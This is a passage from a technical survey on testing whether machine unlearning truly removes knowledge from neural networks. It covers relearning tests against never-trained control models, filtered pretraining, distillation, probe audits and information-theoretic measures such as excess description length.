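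For skills, researchers have to go back to measuring how fast a model relearns, and compare it with a model trained without the skill. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) did this for Korean and for multiplication and division. Models that had unlearned these skills with gradient difference, RMU or a third method regained them quickly in fine-tuning. The researchers then trained a randomly initialized model to imitate each unlearned model. The new model behaved like the one it copied but relearned the missing skill substantially more slowly. Since the two models behave alike before fine-tuning, the difference in speed must come from their weights. It could reflect stored remnants of the skill or a general readiness to learn it, and relearning speed alone doesn't show which.

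## How models that never learned the knowledge behave on both tests

Giving the same fine-tuning to a control model that never learned the knowledge shows how much of a model's relearning speed comes from how easily it learns, rather than from knowledge it already had. Probes need the same control because they can also succeed on a model that lacks the knowledge.

### What each test should show

Suppose a developer trains two models the same way, except that the second model's training text neither states nor implies the year the WHO was founded. A probe fitted on other events should do no better on the WHO date in the second model than on any other fact that model doesn't know. The probe's accuracy on such facts can still be far above chance. *Erased, but Not Gone* showed this with image-recognition probes.

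Retraining the second model on other dates should not improve its answer about the WHO, and a model that has lost the date completely should relearn it no faster than the second model first learns it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, state the requirement in terms of accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}_{V}\left(A(\theta_U,\, R \cup T)\right) \le \text{Acc}_{V}\left(A(\theta_N,\, R \cup T)\right)$$

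Here $\theta_U$ are the unlearned weights, $\theta_N$ are the control's weights, and $A$ is the fine-tuning procedure. $A$ uses the retained data $R$ and some of the removed examples, $T$, and the test uses the other removed examples, $V$. This design adds retained data and a control to RTT.

Meeting the requirement does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model can be slow to learn for other reasons. For example, Glarou and Jaggi's DETER model learned medicine far more slowly than a model trained with filtering alone, although neither had the knowledge to begin with.

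### Recovering pictures that the retraining data leave out

Siddiqui and colleagues worked with image classifiers small enough that they could also train a control. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They had the network unlearn 500 pictures, either all airplanes or a mix from every class. The control started from the same random weights and trained on everything except those 500.

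The experiment used unusual pictures because any trained classifier recognises a typical airplane, so a control would get nearly all typical pictures right, leaving almost nothing to recover. A network usually gets an unusual picture right only if it has trained on it, as with the WHO date.

The control labelled slightly under half of the removed airplanes correctly, and several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the networks on only the retained pictures. The control's accuracy on the removed airplanes stayed at about 50%, but that of networks unlearned with SCRUB, random relabelling or circuit breaking rose to nearly 100%. SCRUB and random relabelling change the network's outputs on the removed pictures, while circuit breaking pushes its activations on them away from their original values.

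This fine-tuning included none of the 500 pictures, so the networks cannot have relearned them. The control also shows that more training on the other pictures is not enough. The weights most likely still held what the networks had learned in the original training.

The contrast was also sharp when the removed pictures came from all ten classes. Adding 100 of them to the fine-tuning data did not improve the control's accuracy on the rest, while many unlearned networks again came close to 100%. With airplanes, the control improved slightly as more pictures were added, presumably because seeing some odd airplanes helps a little in recognizing others.

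Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retained pictures with ones the network had never seen. Part of the effect therefore depends on having the original training data, which an outsider may lack.

Membership inference, a common privacy test, did not detect the problem. It uses a network's errors to predict whether a picture was in its training data, and chance accuracy is 50%. The simple version used in this study was 51.6% accurate for SCRUB and 55.0% for circuit breaking, compared with 52.2% for the control. A more elaborate version might have detected a difference.

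### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues found two properties of the weights that help predict which networks will resist recovery. One is the distance between the unlearned weights and the original weights $\theta_O$:

$$\lVert \theta_U - \theta_O \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_{U,i} - \theta_{O,i})^2}$$

The networks that recovered most easily had moved only a short way. The other property is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

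$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_O + \lambda\,\theta_U, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Networks along the line between the original network and the control perform badly, but accuracy shows no such dip between the original network and the one unlearned with SCRUB. A dip similar to the control's also appeared for L1-Sparse and Catastrophic Forgetting, two methods with some resistance, which shrink the weights while training on the retained pictures.

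The researchers then designed methods to move the network away on purpose. Weight Dist Reg adds the distance to the training objective, in effect minimising

$$\text{Loss}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_O \rVert_2$$

where $\lambda$ is now the importance given to distance. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained pictures. A third method, CBFT, raises the error at the midpoint of the line. It produced the larger barrier but little distance, and it resisted recovery less well than the other two, so distance was the better predictor.

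The table gives accuracy on the removed airplanes before and after fine-tuning on retained pictures alone.

| Method | Passes through the data during unlearning | Removed pictures, before | Removed pictures, after | New pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
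| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight Distortion has most of its effect after a single pass, but even after 100 passes the network ends up above the control's level of about 50%. It also classifies new pictures less accurately. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, across methods, the most resistant networks were generally the least accurate on new pictures.

On Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution pictures, the differences were smaller. After the same kind of fine-tuning, accuracy on the removed pictures was 63.5% for the control, 73.9% for Weight Dist Reg and 93.4% for SCRUB.

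Distance from the original weights is only an indirect sign of removal. Reordering a network's units, along with their connections, can move its weights far from the original without changing its outputs or removing any information. Distance probably predicts resistance in these experiments because the methods increase it through noise and further training, which also overwrite what the weights held. Distance is also not a reliable guide to choosing settings. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable again when they used it with the same settings on a network about twice the size.

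### From pictures to language

The clean result depends on conditions that language models rarely meet. Siddiqui and colleagues knew exactly which 500 pictures to leave out of the control's training, but a fact such as the WHO date may appear in hundreds of documents and be implied by others. This is partly why the researchers chose image classifiers. A language model can infer facts that were not in its training data, so extracting a fact from it does not always show that unlearning failed.

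Some findings also differ between language models and image classifiers. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a form of tamper-resistant training, had some success in language models but added no resistance in the classifiers. Rounding the weights to fewer bits can bring back unlearned knowledge in language models. In the classifiers, it had little effect on the removed pictures until about 8 bits, where the networks stopped working. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that unlearning changes each weight of a very large model so little that rounding can restore the old value.

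The main finding, that training on other material can restore what was removed, has a counterpart in language models. Łucki and colleagues had already restored most of an RMU model's accuracy with five retained examples, but they had no control. A direct comparison requires a language model whose original training left out the topic.

### Language models trained on filtered text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models with 6.9 billion weights each. One training run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, which helps explain why controls for pretrained knowledge are rare.

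The researchers trained every model on 550 billion tokens, first 500 billion of general web text and then 50 billion with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. The baseline model's text was unfiltered. For the strong filter, they discarded every document that contained at least two of 6,178 terms related to biological threats, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter differed only in the second phase, where they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept many of them. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same amount.

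The researchers tested knowledge with WMDP's biology questions in two formats. In one, the prompt included the four answer options. In the other, it contained only the question, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four answers. Random guessing scores 25% in both formats.

| Training text | With options shown | Without options shown | MMLU (general knowledge) |
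|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score at chance without the options and about 10 points above chance with them, although they had read almost nothing on the subject. The options themselves contain clues to the answers. Picking the longest option is right 46% of the time on the full benchmark, and three other language models each answered more than half of the questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers had already dropped the 405 questions that all three models guessed this way, but some clues evidently remain. An unlearned version of the baseline that scored 35% with options would therefore match a model that never learned the topic, and comparing it with the 25% expected by chance would wrongly suggest that it still held some of the knowledge.

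The filtered models could also have scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline and the weakly filtered model on about 99,000 documents containing such questions, with flagged biology material removed. Both models improved by about two points, so the gap stayed about the same.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the filtered topic, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were learning this material almost for the first time, and their scores rose slowly. The baseline model protected by circuit breaking regained the knowledge more than ten times faster. They add that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that assembling suitable text may be a greater obstacle than computation.

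Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was the closest parallel to the image experiment. It did not change the filtered models' scores on the topic, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Before fine-tuning, the circuit-broken models had scored lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions, so an evaluator who relied on those questions would have wrongly concluded that the circuit-broken models had less knowledge.

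O'Brien and colleagues also searched for a fixed change to the activations that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly. On other questions, this change raised the filtered models' scores surprisingly far when the options were visible, but not when they were hidden. The researchers suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If they had tested only with visible options, the higher scores would have looked like evidence of hidden knowledge, even though the models had almost none.

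### Copying a control's behaviour

A filtered model differs from an unlearned one in both its outputs and its weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* separates the two by making models with different histories behave alike. For the Korean experiment, the researchers trained an original model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained a copy of the original model to reproduce the control's predictions on text in both languages, by minimising

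$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{w} p_{\text{control}}(w)\,\log \frac{p_{\text{control}}(w)}{p_{\text{copy}}(w)}$$

where $w$ runs over the possible next tokens. The sum is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and it came close to zero in training.

The copy's outputs now matched those of the control, a model that had never learned Korean. When the researchers fine-tuned the copy on Korean for 500 steps, it still learned much faster than the control. A network that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same predictions learned about as slowly as the control. The researchers found the same pattern for multiplication and division in a model with 300 million weights. Matching the outputs of a model that never learned something therefore doesn't guarantee matching its weights.

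The data processing inequality explains why a fresh network is safer. Let $O$ be the predictions that it imitates and $X$ the texts used for copying. If those texts and the random starting weights are independent of both the answer $Y$ and the teacher's weights, then

$$I(\theta_{\text{new}};\, Y) \le I(O;\, Y \mid X)$$

The new network can hold no more about the WHO date than it can learn from the teacher's predictions. This may also explain why the choice of unlearning method mattered when the teacher was an unlearned model instead of the control. In arithmetic, the RMU model still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for a method that trains the model towards evenly spread predictions. The network that imitated the RMU model was less resistant than the one that imitated the other model.

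Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from damaged weights:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. The damaged network then learns to imitate the unlearned one. More damage made the network more resistant and took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a control trained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) similarly merges the current weights with random ones, repeating the step until the result resembles a newly initialised network.

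The evidence is weaker for a full-size pretrained model. On Gemma-2-2B, tested with WMDP, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\beta$ to zero. This multiplies every weight by 0.75, which removes no information because dividing by 0.75 reverses it. Any removal must come from the training that follows, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The model recovered the knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers also had no Gemma model trained without the topic, so we can't tell how close the recovery was to learning the topic for the first time.

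### When the prompt supplies the fact

A model that was never trained on a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question alone and then with the abstract that contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when given the abstract.

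A model computes its answer from its final activations, so when a filtered model answers correctly because of the abstract, those activations must carry the answer. The same goes for the earlier example of a prompt that mentions the WHO's 75th anniversary. In a never-trained model, the founding year would then be in the activations but not in the weights:

$$I(Y;\theta) = 0 \quad \text{but} \quad I(Y;h) > 0$$

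This doesn't contradict the proof that a readable fact must be in the weights, because that proof applies only to prompts that give no hint of the answer.

Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking often failed even when the abstract gave them the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the topic. Asking the question with and without the abstract can therefore help distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that cannot process the topic. The disruption was reversible, since none of the models resisted fine-tuning on the topic combined with access to the abstract.

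### Imperfect controls

A control model may have seen some of the material it was meant to miss. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the relevant scientific papers in a test set. Its success on web pages is harder to judge because the relevant web pages in the test data came from documents the blocklist had already flagged. Leaks make the control look more knowledgeable, so an unlearned model that matches it may retain more knowledge than the comparison suggests.

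Related knowledge can raise a control's score without any leak. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about the filtered topic to the training text, expecting the models to know even less, but fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. Since the documents were meant to contain wrong answers, the researchers suspect the models became familiar enough with biological terms to exploit clues in the questions. An unlearned model could improve in the same way during a relearning test, and only a control given the same text would reveal that this had happened.

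The control and the original may also differ in general ability. In the Korean experiment, the original model had trained on twice as many tokens as the control, which could affect how fast each learns. The fresh network helps address this concern because it trained on text in both languages and still learned Korean about as slowly as the control. In *Deep Ignorance*, all the models trained on the same number of tokens, but filtering changed the mixture of text. The weakly filtered model scored 54.1% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, compared with 47.1% for the baseline.

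Scores vary even among reasonable controls. O'Brien and colleagues trained four models with different combinations of the two filters, and their scores ranged from 34.0% to 36.8% with options shown and from 24.4% to 26.8% without. If an unlearned model scores within two or three points of a single control, comparing the two cannot show whether a small part of the knowledge remains.

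## Measuring stored knowledge in bits

Accuracy is a coarse measure of what a model retains. If two models both correctly pick 1948 from four options, one with a probability of 0.3 and the other with 0.9, they score the same on accuracy, but the answer has a surprisal of 1.7 bits under the first model and 0.15 bits under the second. Researchers can also add up bits over many facts and compare the total with the information that a test gave the model. Figures in bits support different conclusions depending on whether researchers measured them in the weights, the activations, the output probabilities or over the course of a fine-tuning run.

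### Infinite bits in the activations, none in the weights

After training, Shannon's mutual information is infinite between a network's input and its activations, and zero for its fixed weights, so Achille and colleagues looked for a measure that still works. Suppose a network computes $z = 2x$ from an input $x$ that can be any real number between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows $z$ can work out $x$ to every decimal place, so $z$ holds infinitely many bits about $x$. The result is also infinite for a network that computes $z = 3x$, regardless of what either network has learned.

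Deeb and Roger's criterion, $I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$, avoids the problem by comparing possible training histories. Achille and colleagues instead wanted a quantity they could compute for one network and one finite dataset, so they asked how precisely one has to store the weights for the network to keep working.

### The cost of storing the weights

Their definition needs two probability distributions over weights. One chooses $P$ before seeing the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and $Q$ after seeing it. The complexity of the dataset at level $\beta$ is

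$$C_\beta(\mathcal{D}; P, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\left[L_{\mathcal{D}}(w)\right] + \beta\, \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

The first term is the average prediction error on the dataset for weights drawn from $Q$. The second is a coefficient $\beta$ times $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, the length of a description of the weights for someone who already knows $P$. The information in the weights is the value of $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ for the $Q$ that minimizes the sum.

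A single weight shows how this works. Let $P$ be a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and let $Q$ be a bell curve centred on the trained value $w$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Then

$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

in natural units, which one divides by 0.693 to get bits. If the trained value is 0.5 and the network works only when the weight is accurate to about 0.01, the weight costs 6.1 bits. If the network tolerates errors of about 0.5, it costs 0.6 bits. If the network's error doesn't depend on the weight at all, the best choice is $Q = P$, and the cost is zero. The information in a weight is therefore a measure of how little one can disturb it before the error rises.

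With bell curves of this kind, the measure depends mainly on the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the network's predictions change when the weights change slightly. Achille and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate two classes of points, and the matrix's log-determinant grew as the network learned a more complicated boundary. The absolute number of bits means little, because $P$ and $Q$ are arbitrary choices and describing millions of weights takes far more bits than describing the training labels. Achille and colleagues rely instead on how the number changes with $\beta$.

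Although this measure applies to weights, it can miss a fact that unlearning has hidden, because it counts only what the weights contribute to performance on $\mathcal{D}$. In the two-weight network described earlier, the weight $s$ stores the WHO bit behind a gate that no ordinary input opens. Changing $s$ from $+1$ to $-1$ therefore does not affect the error on ordinary inputs, and the measure assigns $s$ no information. The Fisher matrix is also limited because it depends on the inputs and the model's own predictions, not on the right answers, so a model that is sure of 1949 can have the same value as one that is sure of 1948.

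A different choice of $P$ and $Q$ does capture the hidden bit. Suppose the dataset varies, and let $Q$ be the distribution of weights that training produces from each version. Achille and colleagues show that the best $P$ is then the average of $Q$ over all the versions, and that the expected description length is exactly the mutual information $I(w;\mathcal{D})$. If the versions differ only in whether they give the WHO date as 1948 or 1949, this is the mutual information between the weights and that date. Like Deeb and Roger's criterion, this mutual information is impractical to compute for a large model. The Fisher version is no substitute, because in a one-parameter example where Achille and colleagues could compute both, the upper bound from the Fisher information exceeded the Shannon information by orders of magnitude.

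### Hiding a trace in noise

A network's tolerance to disturbance also suggests a way to make it forget. Achille and colleagues trained a convolutional network twice, with the same random seed, on datasets that differed in one example. The final weights differed little compared with the disturbance the network could tolerate, which suggests that the network had not memorised that example.

However, the noise in this measure is hypothetical, and the published weights still have all their decimal places. In the one-weight model from Rosati and colleagues, the weight ended near $+0.0005$ or $-0.0005$ depending on the label of a single early example. If the model works equally well with an error of 0.01 in the weight, that difference counts as negligible under this measure, but anyone can still read the label from the weight's sign. To remove the label, the developer has to actually add the noise.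 With random noise of standard deviation 0.01, an ideal analyst who sees only the noisy weight would name the right label about 52% of the time.

That is reassuring for one weight but much less so for a large model. If 10,000 weights each contained equally little information about the same label, an analyst who knew what to look for could combine them and identify the label correctly almost every time. The developer would need to add far more noise, which would reduce accuracy on everything else those weights are used for.

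### From the weights to the activations

Achille and colleagues also use the tolerated noise to define a finite amount of information in the activations. If $n$ is the noise that the weights can absorb at level $\beta$, the effective information about an input $x$ is

$$I_{\text{eff},\beta}(x;z) = I\left(x;\, f_{w+n}(x)\right)$$

The effective information in a network's activations is the information about the input that would remain after adding as much noise to the weights as they can tolerate. When the weights tolerate a lot of noise, the noisy activations vary a lot for the same input, so they reveal less about it. Under some approximations, Achille and colleagues proved that this effective information falls as the Fisher information in the weights falls. A network with little information in its weights must therefore ignore much of the irrelevant variation in its inputs.

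This bound is easy to misapply to unlearning. It concerns information about the input, such as the lighting in a photograph, while an unlearning test checks for an answer that isn't in the prompt. The bound also covers only information the network uses. Achille and colleagues note that one can often reconstruct an image from the last layer of a classifier, although the classifier needs only the label. A probe could recover such unused information even when the effective information is small.

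### Why the total is too large to show one fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store two bits of factual knowledge per weight, even when each weight is rounded to eight bits. At that rate, Llama 3 8B could hold about 16 billion bits. Specifying a year within a known century takes at most 6.6 bits, so a measure of the model's total stored information would have to be extremely precise to show whether the model had lost one date.

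Totals are still useful for comparing whole models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compared how far the open Pythia language models can be compressed with a complexity measure from singular learning theory. This measure depends on degeneracy, meaning directions in which the weights can change without changing what the network computes, whereas older theory uses curvature. In models with up to 6.9 billion weights, higher complexity generally meant less compressibility. For compression by rounding, the relationship in bits was linear over much of training. This supports the link between tolerance and stored information at a realistic scale, but doesn't show which facts a model has stored.

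### Splitting the information into unlearned and residual parts

To measure the effect of unlearning on chosen material, one can compare the model before and after. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, published an audit of this kind in January 2026. They gave the same text to the original model and the unlearned one and recorded the vectors from the final hidden layer, $B$ from the original and $U$ from the unlearned model. The target $Y$ is a label that equals 1 if the text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it does not. Partial information decomposition then splits what the two vectors together reveal about the label:

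$$I(Y; B, U) = I^{B}_{\text{uniq}} + I^{U}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap} + I_{\text{syn}}$$

Each unique term is information that only one of the vectors provides. The redundant term $I_\cap$ is information that either vector provides alone. The synergistic term $I_{\text{syn}}$ is information that the vectors provide only together, as with the reversed WHO bit and the coin toss that decided whether to reverse it. Goel and colleagues call $I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}$ the unlearned knowledge, because the original model had it and the new one lacks it, and $I_\cap$ the residual knowledge.

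These equations leave the terms undetermined until one of them has its own definition. Goel and colleagues define the redundant term with an existing estimator called RINE. They fit one logistic-regression probe to $B$ and another to $U$, and require the two probes to give the same prediction for every text:

$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \min_{f_1, f_2} \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad f_1(B) = f_2(U)$$

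If the unlearned vectors have lost the label, the probe on $U$ can predict it no better than chance, and the probe on $B$ must make the same predictions. The redundant information is then zero, however clearly the original vectors show the label. In practice, the researchers penalise disagreement between the probes instead of forbidding it. Since the probes come from a limited family, the result is a form of usable information and a lower bound on the information the activations share.

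The table gives the results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Forget quality is a standard measure of how closely the unlearned model resembles one trained without the forget set.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum of the two (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
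| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits of residual knowledge. The methods ranked in the same order in Gemma and Qwen models. In Gemma, RMU had the lowest residual knowledge of the five methods, but its forget quality was 0.56, compared with 0.73 for NPO. A developer who looked only at forget quality would have ranked RMU much lower.

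Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to $I(Y;B)$, the information in the original model's activations. The original model is the same in every row, so the sums in the last column should be equal, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The sums vary about as much in Gemma and Qwen. Estimation errors might explain this, but they would have to be as large as many of the differences between methods. The ranking of the methods, which held in three model families, is better supported than the number of bits.

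The probe's target label marks membership of the forget set, not the answer to a question. The original model was trained on both the retained authors and the forget-set authors, so a probe on its activations may separate the groups by detecting who a question is about. The retrained model was trained on only the retained authors, so one might expect its activations to show that difference, yet its score is nearly zero. That score is a helpful check on the estimator, but it is hard to say what knowledge about the authors the other scores represent.

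Most importantly, the audit measures activations, so it tests whether knowledge is present there. Goel and colleagues leave an extension to weights for future work. Retraining tests nearly reverse the audit's ranking of two of the methods. On Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, retraining recovered much of the knowledge after RMU and little after gradient difference, whereas in the audit RMU leaves a quarter as much residual knowledge as gradient difference. The facts and settings differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that using this audit as evidence about weights would be risky. Goel and colleagues also suggest that a residual score near zero could certify unlearning. The score is a lower bound, so it can't do that even for activations, since the true value may be higher.

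The residual-knowledge score is somewhat related to recovery. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on a few harmless examples, as Łucki and colleagues had done, and measured how closely recovery was related to residual knowledge. The coefficients were 0.60 for Llama, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a membership-inference score. If these are correlations, residual knowledge accounts for roughly a third to a half of the variation in recovery. The score is therefore much more useful as a warning when it is high than as evidence of safety when it is low.

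### Bits in the output probabilities

Other information measures don't look inside the model. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, give the example of a model trained on reports of the same event in two newspapers, where the developer has permission to use only one. They want to remove the style and wording of the other report but keep the facts that both contain. Their training objective penalises

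$$I(X;Z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{JSD}\left(p_t^{d},\, p_t^{r}\right)$$

Here $p_t^r$ is the model's average prediction for the next token at position $t$ in the retained texts, and $p_t^d$ is the average over the retained and unwanted texts together. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two distributions ranges from zero, when they are identical, to at most one bit. The sum measures how well an observer could tell from a predicted token whether the unwanted texts had contributed to the average.

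This gives a guarantee against detectors that flag suspiciously confident predictions. The guarantee does not cover the weights, although the paper describes the method as bounding the unwanted data's influence on the trained model. In the Korean experiment, a model whose predictions matched a control's still relearned the language quickly.

### Coding the answers one at a time

Measurements made over a fine-tuning run take the weights into account again. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model learns from its training data that also helps it answer new questions. Their measure is based on prequential coding, a way to send a list of answers using a model that improves as the answers are sent.

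Imagine that Alice has a list of questions with answers, while Bob has only the questions. Both have the same model and have agreed on how to fine-tune it. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, which takes $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model gives the right answer a probability of $p$. A probability of 0.25 costs 2 bits, and one of 0.87 costs 0.2 bits. Both then fine-tune their copies on that answer, so the copies remain identical, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next one. If $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the cost of answer $i$ just before the model trains on it, the whole message takes

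$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i)$$

bits. MDL stands for minimum description length. At the end Bob has the fine-tuned model, although Alice never sent him a single weight.

Part of this message only told Bob the particular answers, and part of it improved the model's predictions in general. To separate them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what $n$ new answers of the same kind would cost under the final model $\theta^*$. The remainder is the excess description length:

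$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

$L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on answers that the model did not train on. The right-hand form shows that EDL adds up how much worse the model was at each step than at the end of training. If training makes several passes through the data, only the first pass counts towards the sum, but the final model benefits from all of them. An experimenter can compute EDL from ordinary training logs and a test set.

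EDL is never negative on average if no training step makes the model worse on new questions in expectation. Training for too long can break this condition, because a model may memorise its training answers and become confidently wrong on new questions. EDL also depends on the training procedure, since a higher learning rate might give poor predictions at first and better ones later. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models.

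### A hundred hidden facts

A hypothetical example shows how this measure relates to the weights. It uses 100 independent facts, each with four equally likely options, so each answer gives 2 bits of information to someone who doesn't know it. A second list of similar facts serves as the test set, and knowing one list doesn't help in answering the other.

Suppose the model learned all of these facts and a developer then hid them with one broad change, such as making the model tend to answer these questions at random. The change is still in place for the first 10 answers, so Alice needs 2 bits to send each one. Fine-tuning then reverses the change, and she needs only 0.2 bits for each of the remaining 90. The full message takes $20 + 18 = 38$ bits. New answers also take 0.2 bits each under the final model, so the residual is $100 \times 0.2 = 20$ bits and EDL is $38 - 20 = 18$ bits.

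If the model never learned the facts, each answer takes 2 bits to encode, because the earlier answers don't help predict it. The message takes 200 bits, each test fact still takes 2 bits, and EDL is about zero. Donoway and colleagues prove a similar result for random labels, where the training answers are unrelated to the test answers. Expected EDL is then zero, however much the model memorises.

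In the hidden case, the test facts became cheaper by 1.8 bits each, or 180 bits over 100 of them. That gain must come from the weights the model had before fine-tuning. Let $T$ be the training answers, $V$ the test answers and $\theta'$ the fine-tuned weights. Fine-tuning computes $\theta'$ from $\theta_0$, $T$ and some random choices, so

$$I(V;\theta') \le I(V;\theta_0, T) = I(V;T) + I(V;\theta_0 \mid T) = I(V;\theta_0 \mid T)$$

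The last step holds because $T$ reveals nothing about $V$. The argument is the same as for RTT, with bits in place of accuracy. Counting bits adds a safeguard in case the two lists are not quite independent. Alice's whole message took 38 bits, so even if her answers somehow contained clues to the test facts, those clues could supply no more than 38 of the 180 bits on average. (The questions themselves must not give the answers away.)

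EDL on its own does not show any of this. The table adds some more invented cases, all with 100 training answers.

| What the model has before fine-tuning | Message (bits) | Final cost per test answer (bits) | EDL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that it already states readily | 20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Facts hidden by one broad change | 38 | 0.2 | 18 |
| Facts hidden separately, each in its own way | 200 | 2 | 0 |
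| No knowledge of the facts | 200 | 2 | 0 |
| No knowledge of the facts or the answer format | 210 | 2 | 10 |
| No knowledge of a rule that it can learn from 60 examples | 128 | 0.2 | 108 |

An EDL of zero can mean that the model states the facts openly, has hidden them too well for this procedure to reach, or never had them. The initial code length of the test answers shows which facts the model states openly, but no figure in the table distinguishes facts hidden one by one from absent ones. A positive EDL doesn't prove that the model had the knowledge either. In the fifth row, the model needs 3 bits to encode each of the first 10 answers because it doesn't yet know that it should reply with a letter from A to D, and learning this produces 10 bits of EDL. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer to reduce this effect.

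The evidence that the knowledge is present is therefore that loss on the test answers falls below 2 bits, or below the loss of a never-trained control if the options contain clues. EDL measures how much the model had to absorb from the training answers to reach that loss, so it is closer to a measure of how hard the knowledge is to recover than of how much is stored.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

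Donoway and colleagues developed EDL mainly for abilities, such as arithmetic, where examples help the model answer new questions. Fine-tuning elicits an ability if the model already had it and teaches the ability if the model had to acquire it. In the table, eliciting the hidden facts takes 18 bits and teaching the rule takes 108.

They previewed experiments that test the distinction on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion and a model trained on simple stories. As they added training data, EDL per token fell steadily when fine-tuning elicited an ability but rose at first when it taught one. Training a small set of added parameters started to do worse than training the whole model at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for elicitation and at more than 1 bit for teaching. Shuffling the answers at random brought EDL close to zero,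 as the theory predicts.

In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill in another form, such as multiplication written with operators, and then measured EDL on the target task. The task now behaved like elicitation, and the thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Prior knowledge therefore causes the difference, at least for these tasks. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance.

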